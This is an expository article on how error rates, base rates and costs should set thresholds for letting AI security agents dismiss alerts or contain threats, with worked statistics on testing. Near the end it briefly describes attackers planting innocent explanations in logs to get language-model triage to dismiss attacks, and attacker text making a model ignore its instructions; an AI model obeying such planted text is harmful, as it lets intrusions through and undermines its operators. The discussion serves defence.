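# Reliability thresholds for AI agents on security tasks: error rates and the extension of autonomy

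## What security agents decide and how they can be wrong

A security agent is an AI system that uses tools to investigate or act on security matters. It searches logs and looks up accounts, and in some organisations it also closes cases or isolates computers. Most of these agents consist of a large language model and a set of operations that the model can call. They work for a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to alerts. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) write in *CORTEX* that a SOC often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a small fraction are real attacks. Organisations use agents mainly because people cannot read that many alerts carefully, while an agent can at least look at each one. Whether an agent should be allowed to act on what it finds without a person checking first depends on how often it is wrong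 and in which direction, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that decision.

### One alert, from rule to verdict

Mail servers, laptops and firewalls send their logs to a central system, which compares the entries with detection rules and raises an alert when an entry matches a rule. Many rules are deliberately broad. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs through such a system. One rule, which matched successful logins to the mail server, produced 433 of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, and none of those 433 was an attack.

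One alert from that rule concerned the user rebecca.blake, who had logged in from an address inside the company network. The detection system rated the alert's severity 3 out of 15. An agent that receives such an alert has to decide for itself what else to look at. In this test it could fetch other alerts from the same computer or the same hour, search the logs for a user name or network address, count how often something happened, and look for unusual spikes. The agent found seven successful logins to the account from one address within three minutes.

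Tsegai and colleagues split the judgement between several agents. The first proposed escalating an alert, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because seven logins in three minutes looked like a script. Another agent, which saw the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, objected that the logs showed no failed attempts or outside logins, and that a mail program that keeps reconnecting leaves the same trace. A judging agent accepted the objection and correctly closed the alert, since the logins were harmless.

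Agents inside companies can often consult more sources. Wei and colleagues' agents retrieve the user's record and details of the computer as well as raw logs. In May 2026, Anthropic described CLUE, an in-house system that also reads staff chat messages, internal documents and code, since a conversation about planned maintenance may explain an alert that the logs cannot. CLUE attaches a verdict and a confidence score to each alert before an analyst sees it.

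Alert triage is the final choice between dismissing an alert as harmless and escalating it for further work. An escalated alert goes to an analyst, who can correct the agent's mistake, but Tsegai and colleagues point out that a dismissed alert may get no further review. Microsoft sells a triage agent that starts when an alert appears, closes the alert if it judges it a false alarm, and otherwise leaves the incident open for a person. Wei and colleagues include insufficient evidence among the reasons an alert needs no action, so an alert that the agent failed to explain also leaves the queue.

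### Decisions beyond triage

Agents also judge whether a file is malicious, search source code for flaws, and write the fixes. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), gives the example of a new feature that works as intended but stores user input without validating it. The code has correct syntax and breaks no obvious rule, so ordinary checks would probably miss the flaw. During an attack, an agent may isolate a computer by cutting it off from the network, or disable an account so that nobody can sign in with it. Both are forms of containment, which stops an intruder from getting further.

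Each of these decisions involves a yes/no question, such as whether a file is malicious, whether code contains a flaw, or whether somebody has taken over an account, so the error measures below apply to all of them. Containment and repair add another way to fail, because the agent also picks a target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a test of agents on vaguely worded system-administration requests, records whether an agent acted on the intended object, acted on a wrong one, or did more than the task needed. A test that checks only whether the agent acted could give it credit for deleting the wrong branch of a code repository. *OpenSec* (2026), a benchmark, scores containment by blast radius, which is the number of wrong containment actions divided by the number of correct ones. An agent that isolates one infected laptop and two healthy ones scores 2.

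### Four outcomes and what to count

Real attacks count as positive cases and harmless activity as negative ones. An agent that escalates a real attack produces a true positive (TP), and one that escalates harmless activity produces a false positive (FP). Dismissing harmless activity is a true negative (TN), and dismissing a real attack is a false negative (FN). All the usual measures are ratios of these four counts.

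Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real attacks. The base rate, the share of all alerts that are real attacks, is 1%. Agent A dismisses every alert. Agent B catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly escalates 495 of the 9,900 harmless alerts.

| Measure | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99% | 94.95% |
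| Precision: share of escalated cases that are attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined (no escalations) | 15.4% |
| False-negative rate (FNR): share of attacks that the agent misses | FN / (TP + FN) | 100% | 10% |
| False-positive rate: share of harmless cases that the agent escalates | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 5% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV): share of dismissed cases that are harmless | TN / (TN + FN) | 99% | 99.89% |

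Agent A is four points more accurate than Agent B, but it is worthless because it gives every alert the same verdict. Agent B makes 505 mistakes to Agent A's 100, but 495 of them are false alarms that only take up an analyst's time. Agent B passes 585 alerts to the analysts, and 90 of them are attacks. That is one attack in every six or seven alerts, compared with one in a hundred in the original queue, which makes Agent B useful despite its lower accuracy. Whether ten missed attacks are tolerable depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

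Accuracy is misleading here because harmless cases outnumber attacks 99 to 1, so it mostly reflects performance on harmless cases. NPV has a milder version of this problem. Agent A's 99% and Agent B's 99.89% both look excellent, yet A misses ten times as many attacks as B. Precision is misleading in the other direction, since B's 15.4% looks very poor even though B wrongly escalates only one in twenty harmless alerts.

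Studies of triage also report recall, which is 1 minus the FNR, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Agent A has an F1 score of 0 and Agent B about 0.26. F1 does not reward an agent for dismissing every alert, but it weighs missed attacks and false alarms equally, which few security teams would do. Tsegai and colleagues add investigation load, the share of all alerts that the agent passes to analysts, which is 0% for A and 5.85% for B. They warn that this figure means little without the FNR, since Agent A achieves a load of 0% by dismissing every alert, including the real attacks.

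Security practitioners often use "false-positive rate" to mean something other than the share of harmless alerts that are escalated. Wei and colleagues cite research that puts the rate near 99% in SOCs, but that figure is the share of all alerts that turn out to be harmless. Anthropic reports that false positives fell from about one in three alerts to 7% after it introduced CLUE, which is also a share of alerts. In the table's terms, both figures are closer to 1 minus precision. Agent B's 495 false alarms are 5% of the harmless alerts and 85% of the escalations, so the choice of ratio affects how accurate the agent appears. Neither ratio measures missed attacks.

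The table is also difficult to use in practice because someone has to know the right answers. Benchmark builders know them in advance. In a live SOC, analysts investigate the escalated alerts and so learn TP and FP, which give them precision with little extra work. Every other measure in the table requires someone to go back to the alerts the agent dismissed and find out what they really were. Even then, the FNR covers only attacks that set off an alert, because an intrusion that matched no rule never reached the agent.

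### Correct and complete are different things

Triage ends in a single verdict, but responding to an attack usually requires several steps. An agent can fail even when every step it takes is correct.

An agent's action can be correct but incomplete. For example, an agent responding to a hijacked mail account may reset the password on the correct account but leave the intruder signed in. When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a token that keeps them logged in without entering the password again. A common kind of phishing page relays the victim's login to the real site and copies the cookie that comes back. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026), an account of one widely used phishing kit, reports that intruders could keep their access after a password reset unless somebody explicitly revoked the open sessions and tokens. An intruder may also have set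 up a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address, and could then go on reading the mail after the reset.

Intruders can leave changes in an account that a password reset does not undo. In January 2026, Microsoft described a campaign against energy companies in which the intruder added a mailbox rule that deleted all incoming mail, to keep the victim from noticing, and then sent more than 600 phishing messages from the account. Microsoft warned that "Password resets alone are insufficient." Its responders also told customers to revoke session cookies, delete the intruder's rules, and undo the intruder's changes to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An intruder who has registered their own phone for that second proof can get back in after the reset.

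To score such a response, an evaluator needs two lists: the steps that the situation requires and the steps that it forbids. Completeness is the share of the required steps that the agent carried out:

completeness = required steps carried out / all required steps

For the hijacked account, the required list has three actions: reset the password, end all open sessions, and remove the forwarding rule. The agent did one, so its completeness is 33%. The forbidden list might include disabling a colleague's account. It should certainly include sending the new password to the hijacked mailbox, which Microsoft's *Responding to a compromised email account* warns against because the intruder can still read the mailbox. The agent did neither, so it would pass a test that checked only for wrong actions, as would an agent that did nothing.

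An omitted step is a false negative. The forwarding rule is part of the attack, and the agent either failed to find it or judged it harmless and left it in place. Counted over steps, the agent has one true positive, two false negatives and no false positives, so its precision is 100% and its false negative rate (FNR) is 67%. Completeness is recall measured over steps instead of alerts.

Benchmarks combine the two lists in different ways. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, a general test of tool-using agents, call required events milestones and forbidden ones minefields. Their score is

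score = milestone score × (1 if no minefield occurred, otherwise 0)

An agent thus earns partial credit for partial work but loses all of it for one forbidden act. Milestones can also have a required order. For the mail account, NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, tells users to change the password and then sign out everywhere. If an agent ended the sessions first, the intruder could sign in again with the old password before it was changed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, is stricter about omissions. It compares the final state of the database with the intended one and fails the case if any change is missing or any unwanted change was made. For security work, the strict rule is the better test of whether to trust an agent, because an intruder needs only one way back in, and completing four steps out of five may protect the account no better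 than completing one. The fraction of steps completed is still worth recording because it helps show what to repair.

Either method can misjudge an agent if its lists are incomplete or out of date. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a test must specify the limits of what the user authorised, including which fields the agent may change and whether it may notify anyone, because an agent can reach the right final state through unauthorised steps. Lists of required steps also go out of date. In the 2024 version of its guide to compromised accounts, Microsoft tells readers to complete every step, but none of the steps ends open sessions. An agent that followed the guide would have scored 100% and left open the sessions that the 2026 attacks relied on.

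Planning a complete repair is hard partly because much of an attack sets off no alarm. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on intrusions in which 30–40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts and the rest left only changes on the disk. It scored each repair plan separately for correctness and completeness. The agents were better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and the paper attributes this gap largely to incomplete fixes and less to wrong actions. For instance, an agent would stop the malicious program but never replace the passwords the program had stolen.

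### Who decides, and what can be undone

Organisations share these decisions between agent and person in several ways. With a proposal, the agent recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it and carries it out. With approval, the agent prepares the action and executes it once a person agrees. With review afterwards, the agent acts at once and a person checks some or all of its actions later. An unattended action is one the agent carries out without a person approving it first, whether or not somebody reviews it later.

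The Australian Signals Directorate would keep human approval for actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system, and would allow autonomous action only where it is narrowly scoped, approved in advance and reversible. An action is reversible if somebody can undo its effects quickly and fully, knowing in advance what that will take. Blocking an account from signing in is reversible because an administrator can lift the block. Removing a user's administrative roles is reversible only if somebody recorded the roles, which Microsoft's guide tells readers to do first. Restoring a system from an old copy may destroy every change made since, and the Australian guidance calls for human approval before that step.

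Wrongly dismissing an alert lets an intruder carry on, and reopening the alert later doesn't undo what the intruder did in the meantime. Dismissal still looks like the most reversible action because reopening an alert takes one click, and Microsoft's triage agent already dismisses alerts unattended. A wrong dismissal is also the error people are least likely to notice, because nobody calls the help desk about it, whereas the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will call within the hour.

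## Theory: how costs and base rates set the threshold

How sure an agent should be before it closes an alert or disconnects a laptop from the network depends on how common attacks are among the cases it sees and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Neither is a property of the agent. A requirement of "99% accuracy" leaves both out, so the same score can be more than enough in one queue and dangerously low in another.

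### Rare attacks and false alarms

The argument about base rates is older than language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.00002. Axelsson then asked how likely it is that an alarm is real. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

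P(attack | alarm) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate. The result is what the previous section called precision. Suppose the detector catches everything (d = 1) and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000 (f = 0.00001). Then

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

and a third of the alarms are false even with this almost perfect detector. If it catches 70% of attacks instead of all of them, precision falls to 58%. If it still catches everything but flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision collapses to about 2%. Counting ten records as one event, the network produces 100,000 events a day, and the detector then raises about 100 false alarms for two real ones.

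Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve. Better detection cannot make up for false alarms, because the detection rate d can never exceed 1 while harmless events outnumber attacks 50,000 to one. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

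*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that people in cybersecurity still lacked a clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate means in practice. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large technology company that logs about 415,000 events a day. Simple attack patterns detected 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When false alarms were limited to 100 a day, the same patterns detected 1% of the attacks.

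Agent B from the previous section catches 90% of attacks and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts. In the table, those two rates stay fixed and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Attacks among dismissed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.5% | 67% | 1 in 87 |
| 1% | 94.95% | 15% | 1 in 942 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 1.8% | about 1 in 9,500 |
| 0.01% | 95.0% | 0.2% | about 1 in 95,000 |

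From top to bottom, accuracy changes by half a percentage point, while precision falls by a factor of more than 300 and a dismissal becomes about 1,000 times less likely to be wrong.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that there is no intrusion when the detector raises no alarm. Axelsson saw no cause for concern, because intrusions are so rare that this probability stays near 100% whatever the detector does. It would be 99.998% even for a detector that never raised an alarm. Whether the remaining 0.002% matters depends on how much missed intrusions cost, which Axelsson's calculation does not include.

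### When to dismiss an alert

Let p be the probability that a particular alert is a real attack. Call the cost of having an analyst review it C_R, the cost of a missed attack C_M, and the chance that the reviewer recognises a real attack r. The two options then have these expected costs:

dismiss: p × C_M

review: C_R + p × (1 − r) × C_M

The second term for review is there because a reviewer can miss the attack too. Dismissing is cheaper when p × C_M is less than C_R + p × (1 − r) × C_M. Subtracting the shared part from both sides leaves p × r × C_M < C_R, so the rule is

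dismiss when p < C_R / (r × C_M)

If a review costs $20, a missed attack costs $200,000 and the reviewer catches every attack (r = 1), the limit is 20 / 200,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the reviewer catches only half the attacks (r = 0.5), a review is worth less and the limit loosens to 1 in 5,000. The costs in these examples are illustrative, and an organisation would have to use its own. Only experiments on human reviewers can supply r.

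At a base rate of 1%, Agent B misses 10 attacks among the 9,415 alerts it dismisses, or 1 in 942, which is about ten times the limit. Each dismissal saves $20 but carries an expected loss of about $212. Reviewing all 9,415 alerts would cost $188,300 and avert $2 million of damage. To meet the limit, Agent B would have to miss fewer than one of the 100 attacks. With its current error rates, it would meet the limit in a queue with a base rate of 0.01%.

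The same calculation explains why Axelsson was not worried about events that raise no alarm. On that network, 1 event in 50,000 is an intrusion, which is already below the limit. Reviewing all 100,000 events would cost $2 million a day to prevent $400,000 of damage. This result for raw logs does not carry over to an agent in a SOC, because the agent sees alerts, and detection rules have already filtered out most of the harmless events.

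### One alert and a group of alerts

The rule concerns a single alert, whereas 1 in 942 is an average over thousands of them. An average can fail although most of the alerts behind it pass. Suppose that 9,000 of Agent B's dismissals were routine mail logins with no attacks among them, and the other 415 concerned changes to administrator accounts and contained all ten. The agent could go on closing the logins and send the 415 to analysts, at a cost of $8,300. (Ten missed attacks cost $2 million.)

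An acceptable average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group of alerts. An agent that dismisses 100,000 alerts and misses five attacks has a rate of 1 in 20,000, well below the limit. If all five were among 500 alerts about the backup servers, the rate there is 1 in 100 and each of those dismissals carries an expected loss of $2,000. This is the reason for granting autonomy by action class, a narrowly defined kind of operation for which an organisation grants or withdraws autonomy as a unit. Narrower classes bring the average closer to the probability of error for each alert, but leave fewer past cases from which to estimate it.

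A finer method would use a separate probability for every alert. Whether an agent's stated confidence can serve as that probability is a matter for experiment. Even a good estimate goes wrong when it moves to a queue with a different mix. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to correct it, provided that attacks look the same in both places and harmless cases do too. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the correction is a single multiplication:

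new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 225 of the 1,247 alerts belonged to attacks, a base rate of 18%. An alert with a 1-in-1,000 chance of belonging to an attack there would have a chance of about 1 in 22,000 in a live queue with a base rate of 1%. Given the costs above, an analyst should read the alert in the test, but the agent may close it in the live queue.

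### When to act

Now suppose the agent suspects a laptop is compromised. It can isolate the machine at once, or leave it running until an analyst has looked. An analyst reviews the case either way, so the cost of the review cancels out. Let C_F be the cost of acting wrongly, and C_D the damage that prompt action prevents. C_D is smaller than C_M because an analyst will get to the case eventually, so acting now prevents only the damage the intruder would do before then.

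act at once: (1 − p) × C_F

wait: p × C_D

Acting is cheaper when p × C_D exceeds (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to

act when p > C_F / (C_F + C_D)

With C_D = $20,000, isolating a laptop at C_F = $500 makes sense once p exceeds 500 / 20,500, or 2.4%. Even if the evidence about the intruder is the same, an irreversible deletion at C_F = $200,000 makes sense only once p exceeds 200,000 / 220,000, or 91%.

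This is a special case of Elkan's result that any consistent set of costs for two possible truths and two possible decisions reduces to one probability threshold. He also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. If the laptop is infected, its owner will lose the use of it whatever the agent does, so those lost hours don't belong in C_F.

Yet people often pick a round number for the threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applied the rule to escalating alerts. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The paper compared this threshold with cut-offs of 50% and 70% on a standard network traffic dataset. The 70% cut-off considerably increased the number of missed attacks, even with the same detection model. The analysts were simulated, so the comparison measures the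 harm of a badly chosen cut-off, not how often real analysts choose one.

Costs also change what follows from Axelsson's argument. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) took its base rate from a large 1998 test of detectors, in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions were attempted intrusions. It assumed that ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. At its best setting, the paper's example detector caught 72% of intrusions and flagged 15 in 100,000 harmless sessions. By the formula above, only about 24% of its alarms were real, so Axelsson would have expected operators to give up on it. But at a cost ratio of 500, responding has a lower expected cost than ignoring the alarm whenever p exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. Missed intrusions account for about 98% of the detector's remaining expected cost.

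Ulvila and Gaffney therefore rejected any fixed requirement for false alarms, including Axelsson's. They also rejected the area under the ROC curve, a popular summary of a detector's performance across all its settings, because it accounts for neither costs nor the base rate. By their own measure, a detector was useful only at base rates between about 7 in 100 million and 0.71%. Above that range, it was cheapest to treat every session as an intrusion, and below it, to ignore every alarm. Their arithmetic is right, but they assume that somebody will answer the alarms, and Axelsson worried that nobody would.

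### Why dismissal needs the stronger evidence

Given these costs, an agent may isolate a laptop that is 97% likely to be healthy, but it may not dismiss an alert unless it is 99.99% sure the alert is harmless. The thresholds differ because an administrator can soon undo a wrong isolation, whereas nobody reports a wrong dismissal.

Tsegai and colleagues built the asymmetry into their system, whose judging agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. They had found that ordinary agents ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

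An action that is harder to undo has a higher C_F, which raises the threshold for acting. If reconnecting the laptop took a week and cost $20,000 in lost work, the threshold would rise from 2.4% to 50%. Taking a reversible action first can also make an irreversible one harder to justify. Once the agent has isolated an infected server, deleting its disk may prevent only another $1,000 of damage, which would raise the threshold for deletion from 91% to 99.5%.

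A threshold of 2.4% is still hard to accept, because at that level the agent isolates 40 healthy laptops for every infected one. Doctors face a similar conflict between calculation and instinct. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Calculations from harms and benefits put the threshold at around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%.

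One explanation from de Rooij and colleagues is that clinicians count harm they cause as worse than harm they fail to prevent, which would make them too cautious. De Rooij and colleagues also note that the formula omits factors such as pressure on scarce resources, and this second explanation seems to apply to laptops. One wrong isolation may cost $500, but forty for each real infection could lead staff to work around the security team. C_F therefore grows with the number of mistakes, and the threshold should rise with it.

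Practitioners seem to want a stricter limit. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that leaders might accept errors in one or two percent of an agent's reversible actions. That figure is an average over all actions, while 2.4% is the cut-off for the most doubtful one. An agent could satisfy both if nearly all its isolations were clear cases, but the leaders' tolerance would be the tighter limit if many were doubtful.

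### Handing the case to a person

An agent that is unsure does not have to choose between dismissing and acting. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out when an automatic classifier should decline to decide. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and handing the case over costs c. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule as follows:

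- call the case malicious if p > 1 − c
- call it harmless if p < c
- hand it over if p lies between c and 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the agent decides alone when it is more than 80% sure either way. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so the probability estimates have to be accurate only near the cut-offs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, adds the condition that handing a case over must cost more than a correct answer and less than an error. If handing over cost nothing, the agent should hand over every case. In the two-class rule, c must also stay below 0.5, or guessing would always cost less than handing over.

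Chow's version assigns the same cost to both errors. Here the costs are unequal, and the band for human review runs from the dismissal limit to the action threshold, with a width that depends on the action.

| Probability of attack | If the action is isolating a laptop | If the action is an irreversible deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| 0.01% to 2.4% | Review first | Review first |
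| 2.4% to 91% | Isolate now, review afterwards | Review first |
| Above 91% | Isolate now, review afterwards | Delete |

Widening the band lowers both the number of errors and coverage, the share of cases that the agent decides alone. When Agent B hands over its 415 doubtful dismissals, its coverage drops from 94% to 90% and it misses none of the ten attacks. Chow proved how to get the fewest errors at any given coverage, provided the probabilities are correct. An organisation still has to choose how much coverage to give up for fewer errors. An error rate quoted without its coverage doesn't show that choice, because an agent can reach almost any error rate by deciding only the easiest cases.

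Chow's rule also assumes that every handover costs the same, but a SOC has a fixed number of analysts. When the company in Canale's simulation was ten times larger, the best pipelines found about half as many attacks within the same budget of ten false alarms a day. Harmless activity had grown while the analysts' time stayed the same.

Relying on a person also carries risk. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models layered defences whose alarms pass to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. With very little review, the system acted on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless cases. When the reviewer checked every alarm, the system acted on only 0.7% of harmless cases, but also on fewer attacks (88.5%), because the reviewer dismissed some real ones.

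Whether full review is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong action. Suppose one case in 100 is an attack, and missing it costs $200,000. Over those 100 cases, full review avoids about 12 wrong actions but adds 0.086 missed attacks, an expected loss of $17,200. Review is therefore worthwhile only if each wrong action costs more than about $1,460, excluding the reviewer's pay. In this model, checking every laptop isolation in advance would do more harm than good, because a wrong isolation costs $500. Full review is worthwhile for irreversible deletions, where a mistake costs far more than $1,460.

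### Uncertain costs, other defences and attackers who adapt

C_M is the least reliable number here. Breach costs are probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses make up most of the total. Suppose that 99 missed attacks in 100 cost $10,000 each and the last costs $20 million. The average is about $210,000, which gives a dismissal limit near 1 in 10,000. An organisation with 50 past incidents has a 60% chance of never having seen the large loss. If it hasn't, it would estimate C_M at $10,000 and set its limit at 1 in 500, about twenty times too lax. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could close the company.

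In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues warn that trying to quantify every cost factor usually misleads, and recommend comparing relative sizes instead. They multiply a score for the importance of the target, from 5 for a firewall to 1 for a Windows workstation, by a score for the severity of the attack. Taking over a system scores 100 for damage and a simple scan scores 2. Responding to the scan scores 5, so it is better just to log it. Ulvila and Gaffney are more optimistic about estimating costs in money, provided that an organisation works from its own records and uses industry surveys only to suggest a range.

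A rough estimate of the cost of a missed attack is often enough. Agent B would meet the dismissal limit only if a missed attack cost less than about $18,800, so it should not dismiss these alerts unattended whether the true cost is $50,000 or $5 million. The uncertainty matters for an agent near the limit, where the possibility of very large losses is a reason to choose the stricter value.

The $200,000 figure may overstate the cost of a miss, because an intruder who gets past one alert may set off another. If other defences stopped 90% of missed attacks before they did any damage, C_M would fall to $20,000 and the limit would loosen to 1 in 1,000, but Agent B, at 1 in 942, would still be slightly over it.

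How much to rely on later defences depends on whether they miss the same attacks as earlier ones. Ulvila and Gaffney calculated that responding to an alarm from either of two equally good, independent detectors cuts the expected cost to less than a third. If each detector misses 28% of intrusions, both miss the same intrusion only 8% of the time. If the same agent judges both alerts from the same logs, with the same blind spots, its misses are not independent and the benefit could be much smaller.

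The hardest objection is that attackers respond to the threshold. If an agent always closes alerts about successful mail logins, anyone with a stolen password has a reason to log in quietly, and those alerts become less safe to dismiss. Keeping the rule secret won't help for long. Axelsson noted that vendors cannot hide the patterns in commercial detectors from intruders. Attackers can also move the limit. Lee and colleagues describe flooding a response team with alerts until it raises its thresholds. In the dismissal rule, a flood raises the review cost, C_R, because each review takes time from other alerts. If the true cost of a review rises from $20 to $200, the limit loosens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 while an attack is under way.

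Reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts helps with the first problem, because an attacker can no longer be sure a disguised alert will go unread. A 5% sample of Agent B's dismissals would cost about $9,400. It would catch only one missed attack in twenty, so it is mainly useful for revealing over time that a class has changed.

The other reply is to set some limits by policy, regardless of p. An organisation can require that a person reads every alert about its backup servers, or cap the number of laptops an agent may isolate in an hour. Slankamenac would enforce such limits through the agent's permissions, so an agent that must never delete infrastructure would run under an account without permission to delete it. Written instructions alone are weaker, since text from an attacker may cause the model to ignore them. Fixed limits waste some analyst time on harmless cases, but they hold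 when the probability estimate is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it.

Canale's simulation gives some evidence for this. Language models that triaged alerts removed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks they triaged, and more when attackers planted innocent explanations in the logs. Canale then built a pipeline that sent every alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 straight to analysts and let the model dismiss the rest only at a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated worlds, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the model dismissed none of the 25 it decided. An attacker who adapted to the system also failed to get any of seven attacks dismissed, though that is a small sample.

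The model closed four attacks in three fresh worlds. The better detection in front of the model probably explains part of this result, because a similar limit in Canale's other experiments recovered only a third of the attacks that the model had closed, and adapted cover stories still worked. The policy had no effect on attacks that never raised an alert. The whole pipeline detected 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning.

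## Theory: how much testing shows that a threshold is met

An organisation that has set a limit on missed attacks must test whether its agent meets it. Attacks are rare and a good agent misses few of them, so a test can end without a miss even though the agent's true FNR is above the limit. The lower the limit, the more attacks the test must contain.

### A test without a miss

Suppose an agent misses a share p of all attacks, and a tester shows it n attacks. If the attacks are independent, so that missing one makes missing another no more likely, the agent catches all n with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out an FNR of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough attacks that an agent this bad would catch them all at most 5% of the time:

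(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

That gives 59 attacks for an FNR of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call the reverse of this relation the "rule of three". After n attacks without a miss, the FNR is probably below 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the bound to eight public test suites for AI models. Seven had enough cases to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and none had enough for 0.1%.

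The n in the formula is the number of attacks, because the agent's handling of harmless alerts provides no evidence about its FNR. At a base rate of 1%, a SOC has to wait for about 30,000 alerts to see 299 attacks and about 300,000 to see 2,995.

At the costs assumed earlier, $20 for a review and $200,000 for a missed attack, at most one in 10,000 dismissed alerts can be an attack. For an agent with Agent B's false-positive rate and a base rate of 1%, that means an FNR of at most 0.94%, which the agent can show by catching about 320 attacks without a miss. At a base rate of 0.1%, the FNR can be as high as 9.5%, and about 30 attacks are enough. The test is no quicker, though, because the SOC has to wait for about 30,000 alerts in either case to see enough attacks.

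A test that allows no misses also rejects many agents that meet the limit. An agent with an FNR of 0.5%, half the limit, catches all 299 attacks only 22% of the time. An agent needs an FNR of about 0.23% to have an even chance of passing.

An agent that passes a test at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of being good enough, because base rates matter for choosing agents as they do for alerts. Suppose an organisation tests 100 agents, of which 90 have an FNR of 1% and ten have an FNR of 0.1%. On average, between four and five of the poor agents and about seven of the good ones pass the 299-attack test, so more than a third of those that pass are poor.

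### Intervals when some attacks get through

A tester can allow a few misses by running a longer test. Testers usually calculate the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the FNR at which a test would have a 5% chance of producing that many misses or fewer. The table shows how many attacks a test needs for this limit to fall to each FNR.

| Misses in the test | FNR of 5% | FNR of 1% | FNR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
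| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying software that learned its behaviour by trial and error, recommends adding cases only while early results suggest that certification is still feasible. That saves effort, but extending the test after each miss makes it easier to pass. An agent with an FNR of exactly 5% passes the 59-attack test 4.8% of the time. Extending the test to 93 attacks after one miss raises that chance to 7.5%, and a second extension, to 124, raises it to 9.3%. An "anytime-valid" bound avoids the problem because it holds whenever the tester stops, though it usually needs more cases.

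To give an estimate with a lower limit as well, the Clopper–Pearson method allots 2.5% to each end. Suppose an agent misses one attack in five, five being the number of attacks in one published triage experiment. The limits solve

lower: 1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.025

upper: (1 − p)^5 + 5p(1 − p)^4 = 0.025

The true FNR could plausibly be as low as about 0.5% or as high as about 72%, so the measured FNR of 20% could come from an excellent agent or from one that misses most attacks.

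Wilson's interval is a common alternative. With m as the measured rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(m + z²/2n ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

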